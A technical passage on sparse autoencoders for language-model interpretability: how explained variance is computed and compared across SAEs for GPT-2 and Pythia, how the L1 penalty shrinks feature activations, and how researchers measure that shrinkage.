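| 4 | 95.77% | 33.1 |
| 5 | 94.90% | 43.6 |
| 6 | 93.90% | 49.7 |
| 7 | 93.08% | 57.3 |
| 8 | 92.57% | 65.5 |
| 9 | 92.05% | 71.1 |
| 10 | 91.12% | 53.8 |
| 11 | 93.30% | 59.2 |

The unexplained share of variance grows about tenfold, from 0.85% at layer 0 to 8.9% at layer 10. Layer 0 is easy to reconstruct because its input depends only on the current token and its position. Later activations also carry information from the rest of the passage, which makes them harder to reconstruct.

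Up to layer 9, explained variance falls even though L0 rises almost sixfold. Using more features should make reconstruction easier, so the later activations must be harder to reconstruct with a dictionary of this size, trained this way. The last two layers break this pattern. L0 drops by 17 at layer 10, which may explain some of the lower explained variance there, but layer 11 has higher explained variance than layer 7 at a similar L0.

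These figures are hard to compare with the 99.6% for GPT-2 in the earlier table. That score is for the output of layer 6, which is also the input to layer 7, where Bloom reports 93.1%. The L0 values are similar, at 64 and 57. Taken at face value, the scores would mean that the SAE in the earlier table leaves a sixteenth of the error that Bloom's does, despite having an eighth as many features and far less training data.

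The formula is a more likely explanation. The researcher who checked Bloom's code described a line that sums the squares separately for each token, which suggests that Bloom averaged per-token scores. The first token of each passage would then have little influence. On ordinary tokens alone, the narrower SAE explains 90.6% of the variance, slightly less than Bloom's, as expected from its width. With pooling, Bloom's SAE might well have scored above 99%.

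### The failed replication

The same researcher reported much worse results for Bloom's SAEs soon after their release.

| Test | Layer 1 | Layer 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Bloom's explained variance | 98.4% | 93.1% |
| Explained variance in the first retest | 92% | 82% |
| Explained variance in the retest on OpenWebText | 95% | 86% |
| Bloom's L0 | 14.7 | 57.3 |
| L0 in the first retest | 17.5 | 65.4 |

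The L0 values roughly agreed, so a gross error in loading the SAEs was unlikely. However, the losses with SAE reconstructions spliced in were also far higher than Bloom's, so the definition of explained variance was not the only problem.

The researcher noticed that Bloom's code did not subtract the mean before computing the variance. Bloom agreed that this was a mistake and repeated the calculation with the mean subtracted, but the results were very similar. The squared mean was evidently small compared with the variance in his data, unlike in the example where skipping the subtraction raised the explained variance from 80% to 95%.

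Bloom suspected that the retest used activations from the wrong point in the model, heavily padded passages, or a different dataset. The researcher had already checked that the activations matched, and switching to OpenWebText closed less than half of the gap. Bloom then tried one of the researcher's own SAEs, for Pythia-70m, and got bad results at first. Changing how his code handled the decoder bias seemed to fix this, but it helped with only some of the researcher's SAEs, so he dropped that explanation.

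Logan Riggs, another SAE researcher, found the main cause: the retest used passages much longer than the 128 tokens that Bloom had trained on.

Bloom's SAEs probably do badly beyond that length because of how GPT-2 represents position. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding, so the residual stream at position 500 contains a vector that never appeared in the SAE's training data. Pythia uses rotary embeddings, which encode position inside the attention calculation and add no such vector to the residual stream. This fits with the Pythia-70m SAE's better performance on long passages, though that SAE was also trained on passages of varying length. Bloom also noticed that the number of active features sometimes increased during a passage, which could make later tokens harder to reconstruct.

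Context length may not explain the whole gap in explained variance. The plots that settled the dispute showed the language model's loss, and neither side posted new explained-variance scores for 128-token passages. If the two sets of code also averaged over tokens differently, some of the gap would remain.

### When longer passages lower the score without more error

Explained variance can fall on longer passages even when the reconstruction is no worse. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* tested a publicly released 32,768-feature SAE for Pythia-160M at three passage lengths.

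| Passage length | Explained variance | Explained variance outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|
| 128 tokens | 97.6% | 80.6% |
| 512 tokens | 93.7% | 81.1% |
| 2,049 tokens | 88.1% | 82.2% |

As passages get longer, the usual explained variance score falls by almost ten points, while the score outside PC1 rises slightly. First tokens have massive activations, which add a lot of variance that the SAE can reconstruct easily. These tokens make up a smaller proportion of the sample when passages are longer, and the share of variance along PC1 falls from 88% to 33%.

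A drop in explained variance on long passages is therefore ambiguous. For Bloom's SAEs, the higher spliced-in loss showed that the reconstructions were worse. Without a second measure, one can plot the squared error by token position. If the error jumps at the training length, the SAE has failed to generalise, but if it stays flat, the variance in the denominator has probably fallen.

### A dictionary of the same width for Pythia-160M

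In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a dictionary on Pythia-160M with 24,576 features, the same width as Bloom's. It explains 92.0% of the variance, nearly the same as Bloom's layer 9 SAE, but the two scores are not closely comparable. The newer dictionary has an L0 of about 287, four times that of Bloom's layer 9 SAE.

This dictionary reconstructs the rows of the unembedding matrix rather than activations. The matrix has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and the model multiplies each row by its final activation vector to score that token as the next one. He and colleagues wanted to see how these rows develop, so they fitted one dictionary to versions of the matrix from 32 points in Pythia's training. They centred and rescaled each version so that later versions with larger entries would not dominate the reconstruction score.

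They also computed the 92.0% on the training rows, and they state that it does not measure how well the dictionary would reconstruct unseen rows. This matters much more here than for an SAE trained on millions of activations, because the matrix has only 50,304 rows, about two for each feature. Across the 32 training points, the data contain about 1.24 billion numbers, and the dictionary has 1.21 billion parameters.

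One of their checks does use held-out data. They tested a narrower dictionary of 8,192 features on eight versions of the matrix from other points in training, and explained variance was within about one percentage point of the in-sample level. However, these versions contain the same tokens as the training data, at steps between those the dictionary had seen, so the test measures interpolation over time more than generalization to new rows. Explained variance is also a limited measure of reconstruction quality. The narrower dictionary explained 78% of the variance, but replacing the final matrix with its reconstruction raised the next-token loss by 3.8, more than the entire loss of about 3.3 that Bloom measured for GPT-2 small.

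### What to report alongside the score

To compare explained-variance figures, a reader needs to know how each was calculated, on what data and for which SAE. The formula should specify centring, pooling and any rescaling of the activations before scoring. The data description should give the source of the text, the passage length, whether the SAE trained on it, and whether the sample includes first positions, special tokens and activations with extreme norms. The model, layer, width and L0 are also essential, because 92% with 71 active features is a different result from 92% with 287.

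For the GPT-2 SAE in the first table, a usable report would be: "output of layer 6, 3,072 features, L0 of 64; 200,000 held-out tokens of WikiText-103 in passages of up to 128 tokens, first positions included; centred and pooled in the original units; 99.6% explained variance, 85.9% outside PC1." The score outside PC1 is easy to compute and is the most useful addition for a model with massive activations. If code for finding PC1 isn't available, a score that excludes the first position is nearly as useful for GPT-2, though not for Pythia-160M.

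## Why an L1 penalty makes feature activations too small

An L1 penalty lowers the activations of the features it leaves active. This effect, called shrinkage or feature suppression, increases reconstruction error and so reduces explained variance. In simple cases we can calculate the size of the effect.

### One feature

Suppose an activation vector contains one underlying feature of strength g, so x = g·d, where d is a direction of length one. The dictionary includes d, and the biases are zero. If the SAE gives the feature an activation of a, the loss is

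(a − g)² + λa

The squared error is smallest at a = g and the penalty at a = 0. The derivative of the whole expression, 2(a − g) + λ, is zero at

a = g − λ/2

If g is below λ/2, this formula gives a negative number. Activations cannot be negative, so the best value is then 0.

With g = 3 and λ = 1, lowering the activation from 3 in steps of 0.1 reduces the penalty by 0.1 each time. The first step adds only 0.01 to the squared error, because the error curve is flat near its minimum. The next four steps add 0.03, 0.05, 0.07 and 0.09. A sixth would add 0.11, more than it takes off the penalty, so the best activation is 2.5. A smaller λ would move the best activation closer to g, but it would still be below g for any λ above zero, because a small enough reduction lowers the penalty more than it raises the error.

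The L1 penalty lowers the activation by λ/2 whatever the feature's strength, so weak features lose a larger share of their activation. With λ = 1, a feature of strength 10 has an activation of 9.5, while one of strength 1 has an activation of 0.5.

This reduction does not increase sparsity, as Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out, since a feature counts as active at 2.5 just as it does at 3. If the penalty were instead a fixed amount μ for each active feature, keeping the feature would add μ to the loss and dropping it would add g² in squared error. The best activation would be exactly g when g² is above μ, and 0 otherwise. Statisticians call this rule hard thresholding and the L1 rule soft thresholding.

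### Three features at right angles

When feature directions are perpendicular, the loss is a sum of separate terms, one for each feature, so the one-feature formula applies to each. The table shows a token with three underlying features and λ = 1.

| True strength | Activation | Share lost | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 17% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 100% | 0.09 |

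The total squared error is 0.59, or 5.8% of the squared length of x (10.09). Shrinking the two active features causes 0.50 of the error, and dropping the weakest feature causes the other 0.09.

The code (3, 1, 0) has the same two features active and an error of only 0.09. However, its L1 penalty is 4, so its loss is 4.09. The shrunken code has a lower loss of 3.59, even though it is equally sparse and its error is more than six times as large.

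A token with k perpendicular active features has a shrinkage error of kλ²/4. Doubling λ quadruples the error per active feature, but it can also reduce k. With λ = 0.5, all three features above stay active, and shrinkage causes the whole error of 0.19. With λ = 2, only the strongest stays active, with an activation of 2. Shrinkage then causes 1.00 of the error, and the two missing features cause 1.09. A stronger penalty can therefore increase the shrinkage error while reducing its share of the total error.

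Multiplying the reconstruction by a single factor does not fully correct shrinkage, because each active feature has lost the same amount rather than the same proportion. For the code (2.5, 0.5, 0), the best factor is 1.23. This lowers the error from 0.59 to 0.24, but leaves the strongest feature slightly too large and the second still well below 1. Adding 0.5 back to each active feature instead lowers the error to 0.09.

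### The Lasso and refitting

Statisticians already knew about shrinkage from the Lasso, the "least absolute shrinkage and selection operator", which Tibshirani (1996) introduced in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*. Linear regression predicts a quantity as a weighted sum of other quantities, called predictors. The Lasso chooses the weights by minimising the squared error while limiting the sum of the weights' absolute values, which sets some weights to zero and shrinks the others. Tibshirani noted that for uncorrelated predictors scaled to the same length, the result has the same form as the soft thresholding that Donoho and Johnstone had applied to wavelets, which are building blocks for signals and images.

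With a fixed dictionary, finding the best feature activations for one token is a Lasso problem. The entries of x are the data to predict, the feature directions are the predictors, and the activations are the non-negative weights. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) describes an SAE as an amortised Lasso, because one trained encoder approximates each token's solution in a single pass instead of solving a new problem every time. The paper's loss uses half the squared error, so shrinkage in its notation is λ rather than λ/2.

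In regression, some shrinkage can be useful because it makes the weights less sensitive to noise in a small sample. When shrinkage is unwanted, the traditional remedy is to use the Lasso only to select predictors, then set their weights with a second, unpenalised regression. For the three-feature token, the Lasso selects the first two features and the refit gives (3, 1, 0).

Refitting cannot recover the feature of strength 0.3, because the first step dropped it. It also cannot correct a poor selection. If the Lasso picked a feature that only resembles the right one, refitting will usually increase that feature's weight.

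The adaptive Lasso is another two-step method. It first makes a rough estimate of each weight, then penalises weights with larger estimates less. If the rough estimates for our token are 3, 1 and 0.3 and we divide λ by each of them, the first activation falls by 0.17 instead of 0.5. The second still falls by 0.5, and the third is still zero. Chaudhry and colleagues build a version of this into SAE training.

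### Overlapping directions

A dictionary wider than x cannot have all its directions perpendicular, so we also need the solution for overlapping features. Let D be the matrix whose columns are the directions in the support, and let **1** be a vector of ones. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

Dᵀ(x − Df) = (λ/2)**1**

and therefore

f = (DᵀD)⁻¹(Dᵀx − (λ/2)**1**)

The first equation describes the residual, x − x̂, the part of x that the reconstruction misses. The residual's component along each active feature's direction must be exactly λ/2. Its component along an inactive feature's direction can be at most λ/2, since otherwise turning that feature on would lower the loss.

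For two active features whose directions have cosine similarity ρ, the second equation shows that each activation falls by

(λ/2) / (1 + ρ)

If the directions are perpendicular, ρ = 0 and the reduction is λ/2 as before. If ρ = 0.5, the reduction is only λ/3, because each feature's shortfall also adds to the residual along the other's direction, so smaller reductions bring the residual along each direction to λ/2. If ρ = −0.5, the two shortfalls partly cancel and the reduction rises to λ. The squared error from shrinkage changes in the same way. It is λ²/2 for perpendicular directions, λ²/3 for ρ = 0.5 and λ² for ρ = −0.5.

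With three or more active features, the penalty can raise an individual activation. Suppose d₁ and d₂ are perpendicular, d₃ has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with each of them, and all three features stay active. With λ = 1, the first two activations fall by 0.71 and the third rises by 0.36. The third direction can replace parts of the other two, so using it more reduces the sum of the activations. The penalty always lowers this sum, even when it raises one of the activations.

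Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, tested the residual condition on Joseph Bloom's SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. From the training settings, Dorrell calculated that the residual along an active feature's direction should typically be 2.32. The measured median was 2.38, and 90% of the features had values between 2.07 and 2.70.

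An SAE can show this agreement even if its encoder is imperfect. Slightly raising a feature's encoder bias raises its activation on every token where the feature is already active, so training stops changing the bias only when the residual along the feature's direction averages λ/2 over those tokens. Its activations on individual tokens can still be far from the ideal solution.

Dorrell's calculation assumes that Bloom's code divided the squared error by the norm of the centred activation vector. Without this division, the predicted residual would be only about 0.03, so the measurement is strong evidence that Bloom trained the released SAEs with it. The measurement also makes it unlikely that L0 rises with depth in these SAEs simply because the activation vectors get longer.

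### Frequent features and the decoder bias

So far the decoder bias has been fixed at zero. Training it lets the SAE supply part of a frequent feature's contribution through the bias, without an L1 penalty, and this lowers the feature's activation further.

Take a feature that is present with strength g on a share p of tokens and absent from the rest. Let a be its activation when present, and let b be the amount of its direction in the decoder bias. The average loss is

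p(g − a − b)² + (1 − p)b² + λpa

Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives g − a − b = λ/2. Doing the same for b gives (1 − p)b = p(g − a − b), so b = pλ / (2(1 − p)). Substituting this into the first equation gives

a = g − λ / (2(1 − p))

This back-of-the-envelope result agrees with a formula that Dorrell derived for a feature whose strength can vary.

For a feature present on 1% of tokens, the reduction is 0.505λ, barely above the usual 0.5λ. It rises to 0.56λ at 10% and λ at 50%. Since most features in a healthy dictionary fire on fewer than one token in 1,000, the correction matters mainly for dense features.

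The reconstruction is still only λ/2 too low on tokens where the feature is present, because the bias makes up the rest. But the bias also adds some of the feature's direction on tokens where the feature is absent. This error reaches λ/2 when p is one half. If p is larger, a second feature pointing the opposite way would lower the loss by cancelling the error.

Dorrell shows that, for small λ, the best code uses one feature for a quantity that is active less than half the time and otherwise splits it into two features with opposite directions. If the dictionary has spare features, the single-feature formula therefore stops applying before the reduction can exceed λ. Other researchers have found pairs of features with opposite directions among the dense features of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2.

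### What a real encoder can do

These formulas apply when the decoder is fixed and the encoder finds the best activations for every token. A plain SAE encoder can find them when the decoder directions are perpendicular. If each encoder row equals the matching decoder column and each encoder bias is −λ/2, the encoder computes ReLU(d·x − λ/2), which is soft thresholding.

This bias lowers every reading by the same amount, so a ReLU encoder cannot easily remove weak readings without also shrinking strong ones. Rajamanoharan and colleagues give the example of a feature that produces a reading of about 2 when present. When it is absent, other features produce readings that are mostly between −1 and 1. A threshold of 1 removes most of this interference, but ReLU then outputs only the distance above the threshold, so a reading of 2 becomes 1. Doubling the output restores the 2, but it turns a reading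 of 1.5 into 1 and a reading of 3 into 4.

A plain encoder can also be good enough when the directions aren't perpendicular. Dorrell mentions dictionaries in which no two directions have a positive cosine similarity. These work reliably only if features rarely fire together, and can hold at most twice as many features as x has dimensions. For GPT-2 small that is 1,536, far fewer than Bloom's 24,576.

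The earlier example with three directions 120° apart shows how much error the encoder can add by itself. Because the directions have a cosine similarity of −0.5, the best code for 2d₁ + d₂ at λ = 0.1 lowers each of the two activations by only 0.1. This gives (1.9, 0.9, 0), with a loss of 0.29. The encoder instead lowers the first activation by 0.5 and misses the second feature, which gives a loss of 0.90.

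Chaudhry and colleagues argue that this gap grows when directions overlap heavily. The entries of (DᵀD)⁻¹ become very large, so a small change in x can greatly change the ideal activations, and a single layer cannot reproduce such large changes. The λ/2 rule is therefore a rough guide to individual activations in a real model. Shrinkage can still be large in practice, and Chaudhry and colleagues report a loss of up to about 25% in magnitude on Pythia-70m.

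### Effects on the learned directions

Training adjusts the decoder under the same loss, so the L1 penalty can also move the learned feature directions away from those of the underlying features.

Suppose two perpendicular underlying features often occur together, each with strength 1. If the decoder columns match their directions, an exact reconstruction has activations of 1 and 1, for a penalty of 2λ. If both columns tilt 10° towards each other, activations of 0.86 reproduce the same vector exactly and the penalty falls to 1.73λ, although two features are still active. The tilt causes a squared error of about 0.03 on tokens that contain only one of the features, so it can lower the total loss if they occur together often enough.

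Dorrell gives a formula for the best dictionary when the decoder bias is free. It implies that the learned directions of two features tilt towards each other if the features occur together more often than chance, and away from each other if they occur together less often. The directions of independent features do not tilt. As λ approaches zero, the tilt disappears and the learned directions match the true ones.

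The penalty also favours merging features. If two perpendicular features occur together with strengths 3 and 4, their sum has length 5. A single feature pointing along the sum has a penalty of 5λ, compared with 7λ for the two separate features. A penalty on the number of active features would also favour one feature over two. Merging is most favoured in wide dictionaries, which have enough features to represent common combinations separately.

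Correcting the activations of a trained SAE does not fix such errors. Rajamanoharan and colleagues rescaled and shifted the activations of an L1 SAE without changing its directions, and gained only a small part of the improvement that a different training method gave.

### Regression dilution

Activations can also be too low without a penalty. In regression, noise in a predictor lowers its estimated weight, which statisticians call regression dilution. For example, if a feature's true strength has a variance of 1 and the encoder's reading adds independent noise with a variance of 0.25, the best slope for predicting the strength from the reading is 1/1.25 = 0.8.

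In an SAE, much of this noise is interference from other features. Suppose a feature of strength g is present on 10 in every 10,000 tokens, and interference produces the same reading on another 2.5. Because the readings are identical, the encoder has to give all these tokens the same activation. The activation with the lowest squared error is the average true strength, 10/12.5 = 80% of g. If the feature were present on only 1 in 10,000 tokens with the same interference, the best activation would be 1/3.5, or 29% of g. Dilution can therefore affect rare features more, whereas the L1 calculation with a free bias predicts slightly more shrinkage for frequent ones.

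Raising a diluted activation to g would increase the overall reconstruction error, because the error would fall on tokens where the feature is present but rise by more on the others. Only an encoder that better separates these two groups of tokens would help. Reversing L1 shrinkage, by contrast, lowers the error even with the same encoder.

When both effects are present, the best activation in the 80% example is 0.8g − λ/2, which is 3.5 when g = 5 and λ = 1. Refitting the feature's scale without the penalty, while leaving the encoder unchanged, would raise it to 4. The remaining gap of 1 comes from dilution. Someone who knew only the true strength and the original activation might attribute the whole shortfall of 1.5 to the L1 penalty.

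## Measuring shrinkage in a trained dictionary and its share of the error

Researchers look for the effects of shrinkage on an SAE's reconstruction. They can't measure shrinkage by comparing the SAE's activations with the true strengths of the language model's underlying features, because nobody knows those strengths.

### The norm ratio

The simplest test is to average ||x̂||/||x|| over the tokens in a sample of text. If the L1 penalty makes activations too small, the reconstruction should be shorter than the input and the ratio should fall below 1.

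In early 2024, two researchers applied this test to Pythia-70m. They trained an SAE with 2,048 features, four times the dimension of x, on the residual stream after each of the model's six layers, using six passes through 100 million tokens of OpenWebText. Their λ of 0.002 is equivalent to about 1.02 with a summed error, so by the λ/2 rule each activation should be about 0.51 too low.

| Layer | L0 | Dead features | Norm ratio |
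|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.3 | 101 | 0.887 |
| 2 | 16.8 | 112 | 0.868 |
| 3 | 45.5 | 422 | 0.845 |
| 4 | 38.5 | 248 | 0.861 |
| 5 | 49.8 | 72 | 0.868 |
| 6 | 80.7 | 6 | 0.995 |

In every layer but the last, the reconstructions were 11% to 16% shorter than the inputs. The researchers took this as evidence of significant shrinkage, but the reconstructions would be shorter even without it. Suppose an SAE gets every active feature right but misses some others, which point in perpendicular directions. Then x̂ is shorter than x because it lacks the missed features, although no activation is too small.

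Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that if no overall rescaling would improve the reconstruction, its mean squared norm equals that of the input minus the mean squared error. An SAE that captures 80% of the squared norm therefore has a norm ratio of about √0.8 ≈ 0.89 even without shrinkage. The value for layer 1 of Pythia-70m is almost exactly the same.

More recently, Chaudhry and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on the same model. These SAEs keep only the k largest activations and have no L1 penalty. With 128 active features, their SAE explained 90.4% of the variance and had a norm ratio of 0.954, using the sum of absolute values as the norm. The square root of 0.904 is 0.951, so the missing variance alone is enough to explain why the ratio is below 1.

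Their estimate that an L1 penalty reduces the magnitude by up to 25%, at about 22 active features, uses the same ratio. Their TopK SAEs explained 68% of the variance with 16 active features and 76% with 32, so an unbiased SAE with 22 might have a ratio of about 0.85. Dividing 0.75 by 0.85 gives 0.88, so the shrinkage would be nearer 12% than 25%.

This correction is only approximate because explained variance excludes the mean and the norm ratio does not. In one of Chaudhry and colleagues' synthetic datasets, whose feature directions all share a large common component, a TopK SAE explained only 47% of the variance but had a norm ratio of 0.996. The ratio was probably this high because the mean accounted for most of the length of x, and the decoder bias can supply the mean without penalty. Subtracting the mean activation from both x and x̂ before computing the ratio avoids this problem.

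For GPT-2 small, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reports the first position separately, because activations there have norms of around 3,000. Ordinary L1 SAEs had a ratio of output norm to input norm of 1.00 at that position, and 0.98, 0.92 and 0.91 at later positions in layers 2, 6 and 10. The paper also trained SAEs to preserve the model's predictions instead of its activations, and in layer 10 their ratio was 0.15. Later layers normalise the residual stream before using it, so these SAEs can output vectors that are much too short without affecting the predictions much. A very low ratio can therefore come from the training objective as well as from the L1 penalty.

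### Relative reconstruction bias

Rajamanoharan and colleagues use a measure that separates shrinkage from missing variance. They look for the single number γ by which to divide every reconstruction so that the squared error is as small as possible. Setting the derivative of the error to zero gives

γ = E||x̂||² / E[x̂·x]

where E means the average over tokens. If γ is 1, no overall rescaling would help. If γ is 0.9, the reconstructions are too short and multiplying them all by 1/0.9 = 1.11 would lower the error as much as a single factor can. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), a paper on SAEs for specialised subject areas, uses the same measure.

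Code that already logs the squared error does not need to compute the dot product separately, because

2E[x̂·x] = E||x̂||² + E||x||² − E||x − x̂||²

For example, suppose E||x||² = 1, E||x̂||² = 0.70 and γ = 0.90. Then E[x̂·x] is 0.70/0.90 = 0.778, and the squared error is 1 + 0.70 − 2 × 0.778 = 0.144. The best rescaling reduces the error to 1 − 0.778²/0.70 = 0.136. Although the reconstructions are 10% too short, correcting their length removes only 6% of the error.

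The reduction in error is small because it depends on the square of the bias. Multiplying each reconstruction by 1.11 changes it by 11% of its length, and 0.11² × 0.70 is less than 0.009. The same reduction would be a large share of the error in an otherwise nearly perfect SAE.

In the same example, the norm ratio before rescaling is √0.70 = 0.837. This equals γ, 0.90, times the ratio that remains after rescaling, √(1 − 0.136) = 0.930. The norm ratio alone would therefore overstate the shrinkage. It is 16% below 1, but shrinkage accounts for only 10%, and the rest comes from parts of x that the SAE misses.

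Regression dilution also lowers the norm ratio without lowering γ, because rescaling diluted activations would not reduce the error.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that γ was below 1 for L1 SAEs on the MLP neurons of a one-layer model, and that it fell as λ increased and fewer features were active. They saw the same pattern in Pythia-2.8B, where the results for one attention layer show the size of the effect.

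| λ | Width | L0 | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00003 | 196,608 | 63.0 | 0.868 |
| 0.00006 | 196,608 | 20.8 | 0.813 |
| 0.00008 | 196,608 | 14.6 | 0.798 |
| 0.00009 | 49,152 | 11.3 | 0.769 |
| 0.0001 | 49,152 | 9.5 | 0.754 |
| 0.00045 | 49,152 | 0.3 | 0.554 |

The values of λ look small because the code divides the squared error by both the dimension of x and the average norm. The SAE in the last row is useless because it has no active features on most tokens.

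Shrinkage appeared to be much weaker in the residual stream of the same model, where γ ranged from 0.92 to 1.02 and did not fall steadily as λ increased. Part of the difference may come from pooling tokens to compute γ. Suppose a sample has 99 ordinary tokens like the one in the worked example, each with a γ of 0.90, and one token with a squared norm of 900 that the SAE reconstructs almost perfectly. The pooled γ is then (99 × 0.70 + 900)/(99 × 0.778 + 900) = 0.99, which barely reflects the shrinkage on ordinary tokens. For GPT-2 and Pythia, it therefore makes sense to exclude tokens with massive activations and to subtract the mean when computing γ too.

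A γ well above 1 usually means that training went wrong. One of Rajamanoharan and colleagues' SAEs for Gemma-7B, a larger model, had a γ of 2.18, and more than 90% of its features were dead.

### Refitting the active features

Since a single factor cannot fully correct shrinkage, Gao and colleagues used a more flexible test that finds the best activation for each active feature on each token:

1. Run the encoder and record which features are active.
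2. Keep the decoder and this support fixed, and start from the activations the encoder produced.
3. Adjust the active features' activations by gradient descent to minimise the squared error, with no L1 penalty. Set any activation that becomes negative back to zero.
4. Compare the new activations and the new error with the originals.

If the penalty made activations too small, most of the adjustments should be upward. Gao and colleagues found this for L1 SAEs. For TopK SAEs, the adjustments were smaller and went up about as often as down.

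However, refitting noticeably reduced the error of both kinds of SAE, so the reduction does not measure shrinkage alone. Refitting also corrects activations that the encoder got wrong for other reasons, such as interference between overlapping features. The average direction of the adjustments is better evidence of shrinkage. The total reduction in error is an upper limit on how much correcting shrinkage could reduce the error with the same support and decoder.

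Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, repeated the test on a toy model, with about four active features per input.

| SAE | L0 | Average change in activations | Reduction in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 4.23 | +22.5% | 91.2% |
| TopK | 4.00 | −0.05% | 64.8% |

The upward shift in the L1 activations is clear evidence of shrinkage. But refitting also removed 65% of the TopK SAE's error without shifting its activations on average, so we can't attribute all of the 91% to the penalty.

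### How much error fine-tuning removed in Pythia-70m

The researchers who measured norm ratios in Pythia-70m also tried to correct the shrinkage. They added an adjustable factor for each feature between the encoder and the decoder, then continued training without the L1 penalty. They froze the encoder in all the versions below except the control, so that the same features stayed active on each token. When they let the encoder train as well, far more features became active.

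| What they trained | Reduction in MSE | Perplexity gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| The original SAE with its original loss (control) | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| One factor per feature | 6.0% | 15.6% |
| Factors and decoder bias | 6.1% | 16.2% |
| Factors, decoder bias and feature directions | 8.8% | 24.1% |

Perplexity is the exponential of the next-token loss, and the gap is the increase in perplexity caused by replacing the activations with their reconstructions. The control shows that longer training alone would have achieved almost nothing. Rescaling the features accounts for about two-thirds of the largest improvement. Most of the rest comes from changing the feature directions, which goes beyond correcting shrinkage.

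The results for the last version varied by layer.

| Layer | MSE before and after | Reduction | Perplexity before and after | Norm ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0159; 0.0154 | 3% | 93.8; 78.8 | 0.977 |
| 2 | 0.0270; 0.0257 | 5% | 76.2; 69.5 | 0.948 |
| 3 | 0.0431; 0.0379 | 12% | 85.3; 75.2 | 0.931 |
| 4 | 0.0507; 0.0454 | 10% | 85.1; 75.7 | 0.923 |
| 5 | 0.0645; 0.0582 | 10% | 67.6; 61.8 | 0.929 |
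| 6 | 0.1167; 0.1024 | 12% | 73.2; 61.3 | 1.001 |

The norm ratio is a poor guide to how much error fine-tuning can remove. Fine-tuning reduced the error by 12% in layer 6, which had a ratio of 0.995 and seemed to have no shrinkage, but by only 3% in layer 1, which had a ratio of 0.887. In layer 6, reconstructions that were too long on some tokens may have offset those that were too short on others, or a large mean may have hidden the shrinkage.

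In layers 2 to 5, the ratio stayed between 0.92 and 0.95 after fine-tuning. The researchers suggested that missing features and other encoder errors might explain this, and an SAE that misses part of x should have a ratio below 1. If we assume that the fine-tuned SAEs are roughly unbiased, we can estimate γ by dividing the original ratio by the new one. This gives 0.91 to 0.94 in these four layers, or typical shrinkage of about 6% to 9%, compared with 13% to 16% when calculated from the original ratios alone.

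The 24% figure for perplexity overstates the improvement in next-token loss, because perplexity exaggerates differences between high losses. The reported averages imply that the untouched model had a perplexity of about 40 on this text, in which case the same improvement closes about 19% of the gap in loss. That is still about twice the reduction in MSE, so the errors that fine-tuning removed seem to have mattered more to the model's predictions than the average error did.

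### Why theory predicts a larger share

The formula for perpendicular features predicts far more shrinkage error than fine-tuning removed. It gives an error of λ²/4 for each active feature, which is 0.26 for these SAEs. With 49.8 active features in layer 5, the total is 13.1, or 0.0255 per entry of x. That would be 40% of the layer's MSE, and the same calculation gives 32% to 54% for the other layers.

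Overlap between the active features could explain much of the difference. If k active features all have a cosine similarity of ρ with one another, the shrinkage error is

(kλ²/4) / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

A small overlap hardly matters with two features, but with 50, an average similarity of 0.05 divides the error by 3.45, which would lower the predicted share in layer 5 from 40% to about 12%. Nobody reported the similarities for these SAEs, but a small positive average is plausible because features active on the same token often represent related things.

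Multiplying each feature by a fixed factor also cannot undo all of its shrinkage, because this adds more to strong activations than to weak ones. For a feature trained with the L1 penalty that does not overlap with others, the best factor removes a share E[f]²/E[f²] of the shrinkage error, where the averages are over tokens on which the feature is active. This share is three-quarters if the feature's activations are spread evenly between zero and some maximum. The 6% reduction from rescaling therefore probably underestimates the error due to shrinkage, though not by enough to bring it close to 40%.

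### Why refitting works so well in the toy model

Bal's toy model compresses 32 synthetic features into eight dimensions and keeps 22 of them. Each feature is present in only 5% of inputs, so an input contains about one of the 22 on average. Four SAE features should usually be enough to represent such an input almost exactly, provided that their activations are right. In Pythia-70m, the 2,048-feature dictionary probably leaves out many underlying features, and adjusting the activations of the features it does have cannot supply the missing ones.

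Refitting also has much more freedom in eight dimensions than in 512. With four adjustable activations for eight entries, it could remove about half of a random error if we let activations go negative. This helps to explain why the TopK SAE improved so much even though it had no shrinkage to correct. With 50 active features in 512 dimensions, refitting could remove only about 10%. The Pythia fine-tuning had even less freedom, because each feature had to use the same factor on every token.

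Shrinkage seems to cause most of the L1 SAE's error in the toy model. With λ = 0.1 and 4.23 active features, the perpendicular formula predicts a shrinkage error of 0.0106, about three-quarters of the SAE's average squared error of 0.0143. Overlap matters less here than in Pythia because so few features are active at once.

If we apply the reductions to the average errors Bal reports, the error falls to about 0.0013 for the L1 SAE and about 0.0037 for the TopK SAE, so refitting would more than close the gap between them. But in Gao and colleagues' tests on a real language model, refitting closed only part of the gap.

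### What remains after correcting the activations

Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether their gated SAEs did better than ordinary L1 SAEs only because they avoid shrinkage. Gated SAEs apply the L1 penalty to the choice of active features but not to their strengths. For the test, the researchers took trained L1 SAEs for a one-layer model, froze the encoder and decoder directions, and learned a new scale and shift for each feature. The resulting SAEs have the same architecture and width as gated SAEs but keep the directions learned under the ordinary L1 loss.

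This removed the shrinkage but only slightly improved the trade-off between L0 and loss recovered. Most of the gated SAEs' advantage remained, so it must have come from better encoder or decoder directions.

To compare the decoders alone, Rajamanoharan and colleagues replaced the encoders with a search algorithm that picks a small set of features for each token and fits their activations. The gated dictionaries were still slightly better than the L1 dictionaries at most levels of sparsity. L1 dictionaries also did better when they had been trained with more active features per token. One trained with about 100 beat one trained with about 10, even when the search could use only 10. One possible reason is that a strong L1 penalty harms the feature directions, which tests of shrinkage cannot detect.

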